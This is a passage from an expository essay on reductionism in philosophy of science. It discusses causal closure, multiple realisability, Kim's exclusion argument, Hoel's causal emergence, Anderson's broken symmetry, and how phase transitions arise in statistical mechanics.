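Closure also leaves open whether the smallest parts of the world determine everything else. Emily Adlam, in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024), suggests that people believe they do because they see cloth made of threads and walls made of bricks, and that these everyday examples may mislead them at scales far below the atom. If she is right, reductionists would have to revise their picture of the most fundamental level. Carroll's argument would be unaffected, since it starts from fields and does not depend on what lies beneath them.

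### The evidence from textbooks

In *From Materialism to Physicalism*, the philosopher Andrew Melnyk looks for support for physicalism in textbooks of physical chemistry, cell biology and physiology, which explain one complex system after another by its parts and their relations. These explanations link up, from molecules to organelles to cells to organs, although none of the books is about physicalism. Scientists know of no system that in principle could not be explained this way. Each success makes it somewhat more likely that the rest can be explained too, although how much more likely is a question about induction.

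The emergentist can accept all these findings and add that new powers appear in systems nobody has yet explained. Melnyk replies that evidence can count against a rival view without contradicting it. A defendant's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt even though someone could have framed him. Melnyk also sees no reason why new powers should begin where calculations become too hard for people. They could just as well have appeared in the hydrogen atom. Theory and measurement agree so closely for the hydrogen molecule that new powers evidently didn't appear there.

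Melnyk admits that the evidence about the mind is of a different kind. Brain scans show that mental states and brain states are correlated. When physiologists trace a movement back from the muscles, they find a chain of neural activity that leads into the brain and extends back to before the decision that seems to have caused the movement. They never invoke an immaterial cause in their textbooks to fill a gap.

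Tiehen objects to using closure in this way. He thinks closure may be true only because nothing non-physical exists. By analogy, the Kansas City Royals did not win baseball's 2003 World Series, so every event with a cause has a cause other than the 2003 champion Royals. One could use this "closure principle" to prove that the Royals did not win, but the proof would be silly, since the only reason to believe the principle is that they didn't.

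That may well be why closure is true, but people can have other reasons for believing it. A museum guard who watches every door may learn that only staff entered a gallery, and conclude that the thief was on the staff without knowing who it was. Physiologists who trace movements back to neurons reason in the same way, but they have not checked every possible cause, so their conclusion is only probable.

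The argument then relies partly on simplicity. If physical causes account for everything that cells do, a vital force explains nothing further, and biologists are right to drop it. Tiehen suspects that simplicity is the real argument for physicalism and that the causal argument is dispensable. Gertler, in *Dualism*, argues that both the appeal to simplicity and the causal objection rest on assumptions that no experiment can justify. Simplicity is also a reason to prefer one theory to another only if both explain the same facts. Dualists think that physicalism leaves out how a headache feels, and if it does, its simplicity doesn't count in its favor. The appeal to simplicity is therefore much more persuasive about life than about consciousness.

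### Do the laws hold outside the laboratory?

Nancy Cartwright accepts that the laws of physics are extremely accurate in experiments but denies that this shows they hold everywhere. Physicists get their best results by shielding an apparatus from the rest of the world, and in a 1994 paper she argued that extending those results to everything is a leap of faith. She borrowed Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blown across a city square. No physicist can predict where it will land. In her view, the laws of mechanics may apply only where someone can build a suitable model, and a patchwork of laws may govern the world, each applying in its own domain.

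John Dupré, in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Reductionists usually infer from the completeness of physics that reduction is possible in principle. Dupré accepts this inference, but he thinks that reduction fails throughout biology, so he sees no reason to believe that physics is complete.

Physics explains why a banknote in a turbulent wind is hard to predict, since small differences in the wind soon become large ones. Nobody has found that banknotes break Newton's laws. Dupré's argument requires reduction to fail in principle, but in biology the obstacle is mostly that the derivations are too long to carry out. Chemists cannot write out the full quantum state of even a water molecule, yet they do not conclude that water has laws of its own.

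Some physics has also been tested inside living brains. In a magnetic field of one tesla, the protons in a tube of water wobble about 42.58 million times a second. MRI scanners work because protons in a living brain wobble at the same rate to within a few parts per million, and the surrounding molecules explain the small differences. If thinking changed the magnetism of protons generally, radiologists would have seen it. They would miss an effect on a few thousand particles, so MRI gives evidence that the same laws hold inside brains but doesn't prove it.

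The remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. Cartwright wants evidence before extending a law to new conditions, while most physicists want evidence before accepting that an electron obeys different laws there. Physicists have the better record, since an electron's surroundings have so far never changed the basic laws it obeys. But Cartwright is right that applying those laws to untested conditions is an extrapolation, and it is greatest for the most complicated systems.

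### Which physics is complete?

Carl Hempel raised a problem about the word "physical". If it means what today's physics describes, physicalism is probably false, because physicists have replaced their theories before and will again. If it means what a finished physics would describe, nobody knows what physicalism claims. A finished physics might include minds among its basic ingredients, and then physicalism would be true by definition.

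Melnyk defines "physical" by current physics. He argues that endorsing a scientific hypothesis only means ranking it above its rivals, so one can endorse it even if its probability is below one half. This avoids the dilemma, but someone who asks whether everything is physical wants to know more than which theory ranks highest.

Carroll's cutoff is a better reply for everyday things. Engineers still use Newton's theory to send rockets to the Moon because general relativity, which replaced it, makes nearly the same predictions there. A future theory could likewise replace the Core Theory at high energies and leave its account of atoms and cells intact. That would be enough for closure in brains, but physicalism about the whole universe requires more.

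Other philosophers, including Papineau, define the physical roughly as whatever is not fundamentally mental. Physicalism then has definite content whatever physicists discover, and it would be false if a finished physics needed fundamental minds. On this definition, closure is the claim that physical events never have fundamentally mental causes, which interactionist dualists deny.

### What closure leaves unexplained

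Even if closure is true and the causal argument works, the conclusion does not require each mental property to be identical with some physical property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, many physicalists hold that people, and perhaps androids, could think about the square root of two while in quite different physical states. In each case, the thought is nothing additional to the state that realises it, so the movement it causes does not have two independent causes. Kim argued that this still leaves one cause too many, but the third premise as stated excludes only independent causes.

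Closure is even compatible with some views that reject physicalism. An epiphenomenalist accepts that physical causes explain all behaviour and thinks experience is a by-product. Some panpsychists, who hold that consciousness is part of the basic nature of matter, also leave every equation of physics unchanged. Papineau notes that few philosophers of mind now defend a view that violates closure.

Closure supports reductionists' ontological claim about anything that has physical effects, but it gives much less support to their explanatory claim. It limits where biologists and psychologists may look for causes, but they still have to find them. A biologist who knows that only physical causes act on a population still has to discover haemoglobin, malaria and the formula q = s/(s + t) before she can explain why the sickle-cell gene is common. A neurologist may know that only physical causes moved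 a patient's hand towards the aspirin and still have no idea why the brain events among those causes hurt.

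## Are the higher-level sciences independent of physics?

Many philosophers who accept causal closure still hold that psychology, biology and economics are independent of physics. Their main reason is multiple realisability. They argue that if pain takes one physical form in a person and another in an octopus, then pain is not any single physical state, and no physical law can replace a law about pain.

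### Money, pain and open-ended lists

Hilary Putnam introduced the argument in 1967, against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. In the central passage, quoted in Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Putnam argued that anyone who identifies pain with a physical-chemical state has to find one that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in a creature that feels no pain. He allowed that evolution might always arrive at the same state, but thought it unlikely.

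In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) applied the argument to every science above physics. His example was Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. If a worn silver coin and a full-weight one have the same legal value, people spend the worn coin and keep the other, so full-weight coins disappear from circulation. But people have also paid with strings of shells, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that covered all these exchanges would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of the form "P1 or P2 or P3 or ...". It would also have to include every kind of money people could have invented but never did.

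On Nagel's model, reducing economics to physics requires bridge laws that link "money" with some physical term. Fodor accepts that a true statement might link "money" with the whole list of physical things that serve as money, but he denies that it would be a law. He thinks laws connect natural kinds, which are categories that scientists can reliably generalise about, and a list of unrelated things is not a kind. For example, it is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. It follows that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat, but nobody would call that a law.

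Fodor's account also explains why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. Suppose most of the brain states that can realise a desire lead to a certain action, but one of them leads to a seizure. The psychological law linking the desire to the action then has an exception, although the physical laws have none. Psychologists could remove the exception by giving each brain state its own category, but they would lose the generalisation.

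Fodor rejected less of reductionism than his conclusion suggests. He held that every particular payment or pain is a physical event, and that reduction should mainly explain "the physical mechanisms whereby events conform to the laws of the special sciences". A reductionist can accept both claims, as long as she does not also require every economic kind to correspond to a single physical kind.

### Temperature in gases, crystals and light

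Multiple realisability also occurs within physics, even for temperature, the standard example of a successful reduction. In the 1980s Berent Enç, Patricia Churchland and other philosophers pointed out that temperature takes different physical forms in different materials. In a simple gas it corresponds to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a crystal, the atoms vibrate about fixed positions, and at very low temperatures their mean energy is no longer proportional to temperature. The light inside a hot oven also has a temperature, although light contains no molecules.

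One could reduce temperature separately in each case, but physicists have a general definition. Let W be the number of microscopic arrangements open to a system with energy E. Its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and its temperature T satisfies

1/T = dS/dE

Two bodies in contact exchange energy until adding the same small amount of energy to either would multiply its number of possible microscopic arrangements, W, by the same factor. They stop there because no further exchange would increase the total number of arrangements of the two bodies together. At 300 kelvin, adding 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules to any large system multiplies W by about 2.7, whether the system is a gas, a crystal or a box of light.

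The physical forms of a higher-level kind can seem to have nothing in common until somebody defines the right physical quantity. Nobody has found such a quantity for pain, and there is almost certainly none for money, since what makes coins and cheques money is how people treat them.

Kim recommended local reductions of pain, one for each species. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom object in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* that this replaces "pain" with "pain-in-humans" and "pain-in-octopuses" and leaves out what the two have in common. In 1999 Kim accepted much the same consequence, writing that such a property "has been reduced – eliminatively".

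Esfeld and his colleagues propose *functional subtypes* instead. They expect physically different forms of a property to differ in some of their effects. Two versions of a gene might both make petals red, for example, but differ in how fast the cell makes the pigment. A geneticist could then divide the genes for red petals into subtypes, using only the vocabulary of genetics, and match each subtype with one type of molecule. The general concept would remain, defined by what the subtypes share. This works only where the differences have effects that the higher-level science can describe. Two coins that differ by one copper atom have the same economic effects, so economics has no subtypes to match them.

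### Is pain like jade?

Kim's 1992 paper also presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks that pain has many physical forms and yet obeys its own laws. The analogy is with jade, which the chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade, finds that all of them are green, and then learns that every piece was jadeite, she has no evidence about the colour of nephrite.

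If the physical forms of pain differ as these minerals do, observations of human pain are no guide to pain in octopuses, and there are no laws of pain in general. If the observations also apply to octopuses, the forms must have something physical in common, and pain is a physical kind. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock reports that Kim concluded that multiple realisability would leave psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", but McClamrock rejects this conclusion.

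The dilemma is less damaging if similarity comes in degrees. Both kinds of jade, jadeite and nephrite, are extremely tough because their crystals interlock. A geologist who knew this could generalise about toughness from one to the other, but not about density. Kim would be right that the two minerals share something physical, but this shared feature is the way their crystals are arranged, which minerals of quite different composition can also have.

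Biology has many such cases. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro posed a similar dilemma for the special sciences, and Rosenberg (2001) replied that Shapiro had overlooked the most important source of multiple realisation in nature, natural selection, which favours useful effects whatever structure produces them. Winter flounder and ocean pout, for instance, have antifreeze proteins of quite different shapes, but both proteins stick to small ice crystals in the blood and stop them growing. Biologists can generalise about fish with antifreeze because freezing water kills fish without it, while chemists can explain how each protein works.

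### When is a more general explanation better?

In 1975 Putnam gave a related argument about explanation. A cube 15/16 of an inch on each side will pass through a square hole 1 inch wide but not through a round hole 1 inch across. Geometry explains why, since each face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Putnam thought a calculation of what every atom does would be a terrible explanation, or none at all, because a cube of any rigid material would behave the same way.

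Sober answers that generality and depth are separate virtues of an explanation. He imagines that cigarette smoke always contains one of two harmful ingredients. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ingredient A gives smokers a 20 per cent chance of lung cancer and ingredient B a 10 per cent chance. If half of all smokers inhale each, the risk for smokers in general is 15 per cent. If manufacturers change their tobacco so that four smokers in five inhale A, the general risk rises to 18 per cent, although neither ingredient has become more dangerous. The statement about smoking covers more people, but the reductive explanation, which refers to the ingredients, gives each smoker a more accurate risk and explains why the general figure changed.

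Sober also doubts the claim that no law can contain a list. The law that water at normal pressure boils above 100°C covers water at 101°C, at 102°C and so on. And if every physical form of one property leads to some physical form of another, then anything with the first property comes to have the second. Fodor denies that this derivation explains the higher-level law, because the statements that link the levels are not laws. But if those statements are true, and could not be false given the laws of physics, the derivation leaves little unexplained except why so many different physical forms behave alike.

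### How common is multiple realisation?

Both sides of this debate have usually assumed that the examples of multiple realisation are real. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), doubt that it is common in psychology and neuroscience. They count a case only if two things do the same job in relevantly different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not qualify, because they pull the cork in the same way. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with gears are better candidates.

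The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale among the earlier sceptics. In 1999 they argued that philosophers had compared a broad mental category, such as pain, with a very detailed description of the brain, which makes the variety of brain states look greater than it is. Neuroscientists use a less detailed description when they identify the same brain areas in people and monkeys.

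Some cases pass a strict test. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small neural circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. They varied the strength of the connections and the electrical properties of the neurons. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm like the one measured in real animals, and some of these had very different settings from one another. Real neurons constantly replace their ion channels, so one animal's circuit may pass through several such settings in its lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* calls this possibility more radical than variation between species, because even a local reduction to one animal's brain would then have to list several physical settings for the same rhythm.

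But the simulations are also a reduction, because Prinz and her colleagues computed the rhythm of every version of the circuit from the currents in its neurons. Different sets of currents produced the rhythm, so no single set can define it, but the researchers could still explain it in each circuit.

### Kim's exclusion argument

If a higher-level property is not identical with any physical property, one can ask whether it causes anything. Kim developed his argument that it does not over several decades, most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). For the woman who reaches for an aspirin, it runs as follows:

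1. **Dependence.** A brain event realises the headache, and she could not have that brain event without the headache.
2. **Irreducibility.** The headache is not identical with the brain event.
3. **Closure.** The brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the movement of her arm.
4. **Exclusion.** If an event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, nothing else at that time also causes it, unless it has two independent causes, as in the case of the two bullets.
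5. **No regular double causes.** Her arm movement is not a case like the two bullets.
6. **Conclusion.** The headache does not cause her arm to move.

The argument also covers effects within the mind. Suppose the headache makes her worry. The worry depends on its own brain event, so Kim held that the headache could cause the worry only by causing that brain event, and the argument then applies to the brain event. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, physicalists who accept multiple realisability must therefore either deny that mental types are genuine properties that make a causal difference or identify them with physical types. Kim preferred identification wherever it was possible.

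The same reasoning seems to imply that volcanoes, genes and money cause nothing. The philosopher Ned Block objected that causal powers would drain down to the lowest level of physics, and would drain away entirely if there were no lowest level. Kim answered that a table with a mass of 10 kilograms can do things that none of its molecules can. Its mass belongs to the molecules taken together, so it doesn't compete with theirs. He meant the argument to apply to functional properties, such as being in pain, which an object has because some other property of the same object plays a certain role. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the table's mass, but it still applies to fitness and being money, which are functional properties.

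The exclusion premise is the doubtful one. It is plausible for independent causes, but the brain event cannot occur without the headache, so it would be no coincidence if both caused the movement.

### The pigeon and the scarlet triangle

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo argued against exclusion with the example of Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. Scarlet is a shade of red, so the triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck. By Kim's reasoning, its being red would then have had no effect.

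Yablo drew the opposite conclusion. The pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, but not at a blue one. The triangle's redness is therefore *proportional* to the pecking, since it includes what made the difference and nothing more, whereas being scarlet is too specific and being coloured too general. Likewise, if the woman would still have gone to the medicine cabinet had her headache taken a slightly different form in the brain, the headache is a better candidate for the cause than the exact brain event.

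Kim's defenders reply that pain may not be related to its physical forms as red is to scarlet, because two shades of red differ in colour, whereas two physical forms of the same pain need not differ in how they feel or what they do. The rule can also give odd results. If Sophie would also peck when someone tickled her chin, "seeing red or feeling a tickle" would fit her pecking better than "seeing red", although nobody tickled her. Their main reply is that proportionality is a guide to which cause to mention, and that the light from the scarlet surface still did everything needed to make Sophie peck.

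### What would happen if someone intervened?

According to James Woodward's *interventionist* theory of causation, X causes Y, roughly, if someone could change Y, or its probability, by changing X without interfering with Y in any other way. This test replaces the idea of one event pushing another. It implies that headaches cause people to take aspirin, since curing a person's headache stops them from taking it.

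Woodward illustrates the theory with experiments on monkeys. In 2004 Sam Musallam and colleagues recorded from neurons in a part of the brain that helps plan reaching, and used their combined activity to work out where a monkey intended to reach. Individual neurons can fire differently on two occasions when the monkey intends the same movement. If the neurons had fired slightly differently but the intention had been the same, the monkey would have reached for the same place, whereas a different intention would have changed the reach.

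A higher-level cause is well defined only if its different physical forms have nearly the same effect, and not every higher-level quantity meets this condition. For years doctors treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. But the total includes two types, LDL and HDL, and raising LDL increases the risk while raising HDL does not. The effect of raising total cholesterol therefore depends on which type is raised, so the total has no single effect on heart disease. Scientists have to find out case by case which quantities meet the condition.

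Michael Baumgartner used Woodward's own definitions to defend Kim. Nobody can change the headache without also changing the brain. Since the brain also affects the arm, Baumgartner argued, no intervention changes the arm through the headache alone, so headaches fail Woodward's test. Woodward then changed his definition so that a property's lower-level basis no longer counts as a rival cause. Baumgartner replied that the revised test cannot distinguish a headache that moves the arm from one that merely accompanies the brain event that does. He is right, but a test that required holding the brain fixed while changing the headache would require something impossible on Kim's own first premise.

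Kim thought that causes must produce their effects, not just make a difference to them. But if Russell was right that fundamental physics contains no causes, it contains no production either, so Kim cannot use production to show that physical events are causes and headaches are not. Higher-level causes are real in the sense of "cause" that doctors and engineers use, though they do nothing beyond what their physical forms do.

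### Can wholes act on their parts?

In *downward causation*, something at a higher level affects things at a lower one. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry's example was a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its molecules along. In 1974 the psychologist Donald Campbell gave the example of soldier termites' jaws. Selection favours termites whose jaws work well, and so affects which proteins later termites' jaws contain.

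Reductionists can accept both examples. The wheel's shape at one moment helps determine where its molecules are at the next, but that shape is an arrangement of those molecules. The history of termites also consists of physical events. Reductionism would fail if the wheel moved its molecules in a way that gravity, the ground and the forces between molecules did not account for, and nobody has observed this.

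In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) complains that talk of top-down causation confuses genuine higher-level causes with part-whole relations and the effects of context. He proposes to detect the genuine causes by calculation.

### Four states or two?

Hoel, a neuroscientist, uses a measure called *effective information*. It is the amount of information, in bits, that a system's current state gives about its next state when the system is set to each of its possible states with equal probability. One of his examples is a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. Once in state 4, it stays there.

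Averaged over all four starting states, the four possible next states are equally likely, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. For three of the four starting states, knowing the state still leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the next one. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

If we now group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B, A always leads to A and B always leads to B. When the system starts in A or B with equal probability, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, more than at the finer level. Hoel calls this increase *causal emergence*. He compares the grouping to an error-correcting code, in which a sender uses fewer distinct signals so that the receiver can tell them apart despite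 noise.

The computer scientist Aaronson, in a jokingly titled blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, replied that the gain comes from using different starting probabilities in the two calculations. If the four states are equally likely, the system has a ¾ chance of being in A, but in Hoel's second calculation that chance is ½. With the original probabilities, the uncertainty about whether the system is in A or B is ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits, the same as the figure for the four states. If the probabilities are instead chosen to match the second calculation, with ½ for state 4 and 1/6 for each of the others, the four-state description yields 1 bit, the same as the grouped one. When the probabilities match, the finer description never contains less information about the future, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group.

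In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) defends the equal probabilities. He argues that someone studying how a light switch affects a bulb treats "on" and "off" alike, without weighting them by the number of atoms involved. He also changes the theory so that it no longer depends on this choice. The new measure divides effective information by its largest possible value, which is log₂ n for a system with n states. In the four-state example, it is 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41 at the fine level and 1 for the grouped system. Grouping only states 1 and 2 gives about 0.58. Hoel credits each level with what it adds, here about 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42, so several levels can contribute instead of only one, as in the first version of the theory.

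When the probabilities match, the grouped system still scores higher on the new measure, at 0.81/1 = 0.81, twice the fine-level score of 0.41. But both descriptions contain the same 0.81 bits about what will happen next. The score doubles because the coarse description has a capacity of only 1 bit and the fine one has 2. That is a good reason for a scientist to prefer the coarse description, but it is not evidence of a cause that the fine description leaves out.

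Hoel himself says that the grouped systems are fully reducible. He also accepts that causal emergence disappears if every fine-level state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. An isolated system in classical mechanics behaves this way. He answers that only a model of the whole universe could meet this condition, and that nobody could intervene on the universe from outside. Models of neurons and cells do contain noise, but much of it comes from what the models leave out.

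*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel 2025) extends the revised theory to every way of grouping a system's states. Eight states allow 4,140 groupings, and most are useless. In one system with six states, the full description scores 0.63, an arbitrary grouping scores 0.13, and a well-chosen one scores 0.84. Jansma and Hoel reject reductionism because they think it would mean that the causes described by most sciences have no effects of their own. A reductionist could still use their method, which does not depend on that view, to find the levels at which a complicated system is easiest to understand.

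### The independence that remains

The higher-level sciences are independent of physics in their vocabulary. Fodor argued that even if brains were on the outside, neurologists would still need psychological categories to know which differences between neurons to ignore. He was answering the suggestion that people study psychology only because neurons are small and hidden inside the skull.

Higher-level explanations are only partly independent of physics. Gresham's law explains a shortage of good coins without any physics, and it covers cases that no single physical account would group together. But the law still needs an explanation. In 1997 Fodor asked why there is anything except physics, and admitted that he did not know why so many different arrangements of particles produce the same reliable patterns. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, favours a reductionist answer,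 in which the laws of physics, together with probabilities for how the universe began, make those patterns likely. Nobody can derive the patterns of economics this way. Many patterns do have more limited explanations. Selection explains antifreeze in fish, people's preference for keeping good coins explains Gresham's law, and physicists can explain why some physically different systems behave alike, which they call universality.

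The causes that higher-level sciences describe are real, but not independent of physical causes. Sober explains this in terms of probability. If the physical facts at one time determine the higher-level facts at that time, then adding the higher-level facts to a complete physical description changes no prediction. Adding physical facts to a higher-level description often does change predictions, as when a smoker learns which ingredient she has inhaled. Most defenders of multiple realisability accept that physical facts determine higher-level ones, so they are committed to this asymmetry too.

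## Does emergence contradict reductionism?

Scientists who doubt reductionism often appeal to *emergence*, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack. The dispute is over whether all of these properties follow from the lower level. The most quoted article on the subject, by the physicist Philip Anderson, is less hostile to reductionism than its reputation suggests.

### Anderson's "More Is Different"

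In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws control everything, including minds and bodies. But he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that people could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. Large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody finds by extrapolating from a few, and he considered research into that behaviour as fundamental as any other. He denied that psychology is applied biology or that biology is applied chemistry, and he was arguing against colleagues who thought that only particle physicists studied anything fundamental.

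Anderson's simplest example was ammonia. Chemists draw the molecule as a pyramid with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the tip and three positively charged hydrogen atoms at the base. But quantum mechanics implies that a molecule in an unchanging state cannot be lopsided in this way. The pyramid shape is consistent with this because it is not an unchanging state. The nitrogen atom tunnels through the hydrogens and back, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second, and only an equal mixture of the two pyramids stays the same over time. Phosphorus trifluoride, a heavier pyramid-shaped molecule, should also invert, but Anderson noted that nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never do. In a large crystal the switch would take longer than the age of the universe, so the crystal keeps an asymmetry that the laws lack.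 Physicists call this *broken symmetry*, and Anderson used it to explain magnets, crystals and superconductors.

He pointed out that physicists knew every law they needed to explain superconductivity about 30 years before anyone explained it. The delay is good evidence that reconstruction is hard, but not that superconductivity fails to follow from the laws, since the explanation John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer found in 1957 relied on those same laws.

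Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025) write in *Philip Warren Anderson* that Anderson's article "refuted the reductionist approach to science". That goes further than Anderson did. He wrote that he fully accepted reductionism and denied only that it lets anyone rebuild the world.

### What scientists now mean by emergence

Recent definitions are mostly as mild as Anderson's position. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its individual parts do not. A piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. McKenzie, a physicist, reviews other features associated with emergence, such as unpredictability, irreducibility and sudden jumps, and concludes that nobody has shown that any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty. This definition is so broad that it includes the triangular shape of three stones arranged in a triangle, which nobody considers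 a problem for physics.

*What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) adds the requirement that many detailed states correspond to one simpler description, which must still allow good predictions after most of the detail is gone. Temperature meets this requirement only in large systems. In a system of N particles, temperature fluctuates by a fraction of about 1/√N, which is 10 per cent for 100 particles and one part in 100 billion for 10²² particles.

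Another of Rizi's examples is herd immunity. One person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. If people mix evenly and more than 14 in 15 are immune, each case leads to less than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out. No individual has herd immunity, but it follows from facts about who can infect whom. Rizi concludes that reductionism is "not wrong" but "insufficient for understanding the universe". A reductionist who claims only that explanations exist in principle can agree.

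### Weak emergence in the Game of Life

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau gave weak emergence a stricter definition. He called a feature of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

He illustrated this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Each cell on a grid of squares is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. In a row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while the end ones have one each and die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle one each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, and at the next step it turns back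 into a row.

Other patterns are much harder to foresee, and people learned what they do by running the rules. The glider, a pattern of five cells, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal, although no cell ever moves. The R-pentomino also has only five cells, but it grows chaotically for 1,103 steps before settling into a stable collection that includes six gliders travelling away.

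In the Game of Life, you can predict a glider's path without following individual cells, as long as nothing gets in its way. This "law of motion" has exceptions, like Fodor's laws of the special sciences, and the rules for the cells explain both the law and the exceptions. If someone found a shortcut for predicting the R-pentomino's behavior, that behavior would no longer be weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, although nothing on the grid would have changed. Weak emergence therefore concerns how much work a derivation takes, and reductionists have no reason to deny that it exists.

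### What would strong emergence look like?

On C. D. Broad's view of strong emergence, scientists would need a separate law for each kind of whole with an emergent property, because they could not deduce the property from how the parts behave elsewhere. David Chalmers gave a similar definition in 2006 and thinks consciousness is the one clear case.

A strongly emergent power over matter would leave evidence, because a system with that power would behave differently from what physicists calculate using laws tested on its parts and on simpler systems. To count as evidence, the difference would have to be larger than the errors in either the measurements or the calculation, remain when the calculation improved, appear only in certain arrangements, and have no explanation in terms of an overlooked particle or force.

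Nuclear physics provides an apparent example of this. The nucleus of tritium contains one proton and two neutrons, and pulling them apart takes 8.48 MeV. Calculations that use only forces between pairs of these particles, fitted to data on pairs, typically give between 7.6 and 8.0 MeV. To account for the difference, physicists add a force that acts only when three particles are close together. If protons and neutrons had no parts, this force might have been a basic law about trios. But they consist of quarks and gluons, and one neighbour can distort a proton or neutron in a way that changes how it affects another, so reductionists should expect a three-particle force.

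This kind of test gets weaker as systems get larger. For hydrogen molecules, calculation and measurement agree to within one part in a billion, but nobody can calculate a cell's behavior accurately enough to detect a small extra force. So the case against strong emergence in cells depends on the broader evidence for causal closure.

### Why a finite magnet cannot jump

Phase transitions such as boiling and magnetisation raise a different problem. In thermodynamics they are abrupt. Physicists describe them with the *free energy* F, whose slopes give quantities such as density and magnetisation, and an abrupt change means that F has a kink or some other break in its smoothness. Statistical mechanics gives

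F = −kT ln Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−E/kT) over every possible state of the system and E is the energy of each state. For a magnet with finitely many atoms, Z is usually a finite sum of smooth, positive terms, so its logarithm is smooth too. The magnetisation can then change very fast but can never jump. Only infinitely many atoms allow a true jump. Physicists were slow to accept this. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, recall that Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote at a meeting in 1937.

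A toy model makes the problem less mysterious. Suppose a magnet consists of N *spins*, tiny magnets that point up or down, and that they can flip only as one block. Let x be the strength of the outside magnetic field relative to the heat, so that x = μB/kT, where B is the field and μ is the strength of one spin. The block has two states, all up, with weight e^(Nx), and all down, with weight e^(−Nx). The mean magnetisation per spin is

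(e^(Nx) − e^(−Nx)) / (e^(Nx) + e^(−Nx)) = tanh(Nx)

In a weak field with x = 0.001, the magnetisation is 0.01 for N = 10, 0.76 for N = 1,000 and 1.00 for N = 10,000. As the field passes through zero, the magnetisation swings from −1 to +1, and the swing gets steeper as N grows. With 10²⁰ spins, each as strong as an electron's, a field about ten trillion times weaker than the Earth's would produce a magnetisation of 0.76 at room temperature. No laboratory could distinguish such a steep swing from a jump. Real spins can flip separately, but below a critical temperature their interactions keep most of them aligned, so a real magnet behaves somewhat like the block.

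In 1952 Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee showed how the jump develops. The logarithm of Z can lose its smoothness only where Z is zero. In the toy model, Z = e^(Nx) + e^(−Nx), which is never zero for any real field but is zero at the complex value x = iπ/(2N), where i is the square root of −1. This point is 0.16 away from zero field for N = 10, and 0.00016 away for N = 10,000. In the infinite limit it reaches zero field, and the jump appears there. The jump therefore follows from the theory of spins and the infinite limit, without any new law.

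### Universality and renormalisation

Some phase transitions are gradual. When someone heats a magnet, its magnetisation shrinks to zero at the critical temperature, which is around 450°C for a fridge magnet. Let t be the remaining distance to that temperature, as a fraction of it. Just below the critical temperature, the magnetisation is proportional to t^β, and for magnets whose spins point in one of two opposite directions, β is about 0.33. As a fluid approaches its own critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour vanishes with the same β. Getting ten times closer roughly halves either quantity. Xenon atoms have little in common with the spins in a magnet, so this is multiple realisability within physics. Physicists call it *universality*, and they explain it by *renormalisation*, which has four steps:

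1. Divide the spins into blocks and give each block a single value, for example by majority vote.
2. Add up all the arrangements of spins inside the blocks to work out how the blocks affect one another.
3. Shrink the picture until the blocks are the size of the original spins, and compare the new interactions with the old ones.
4. Repeat.

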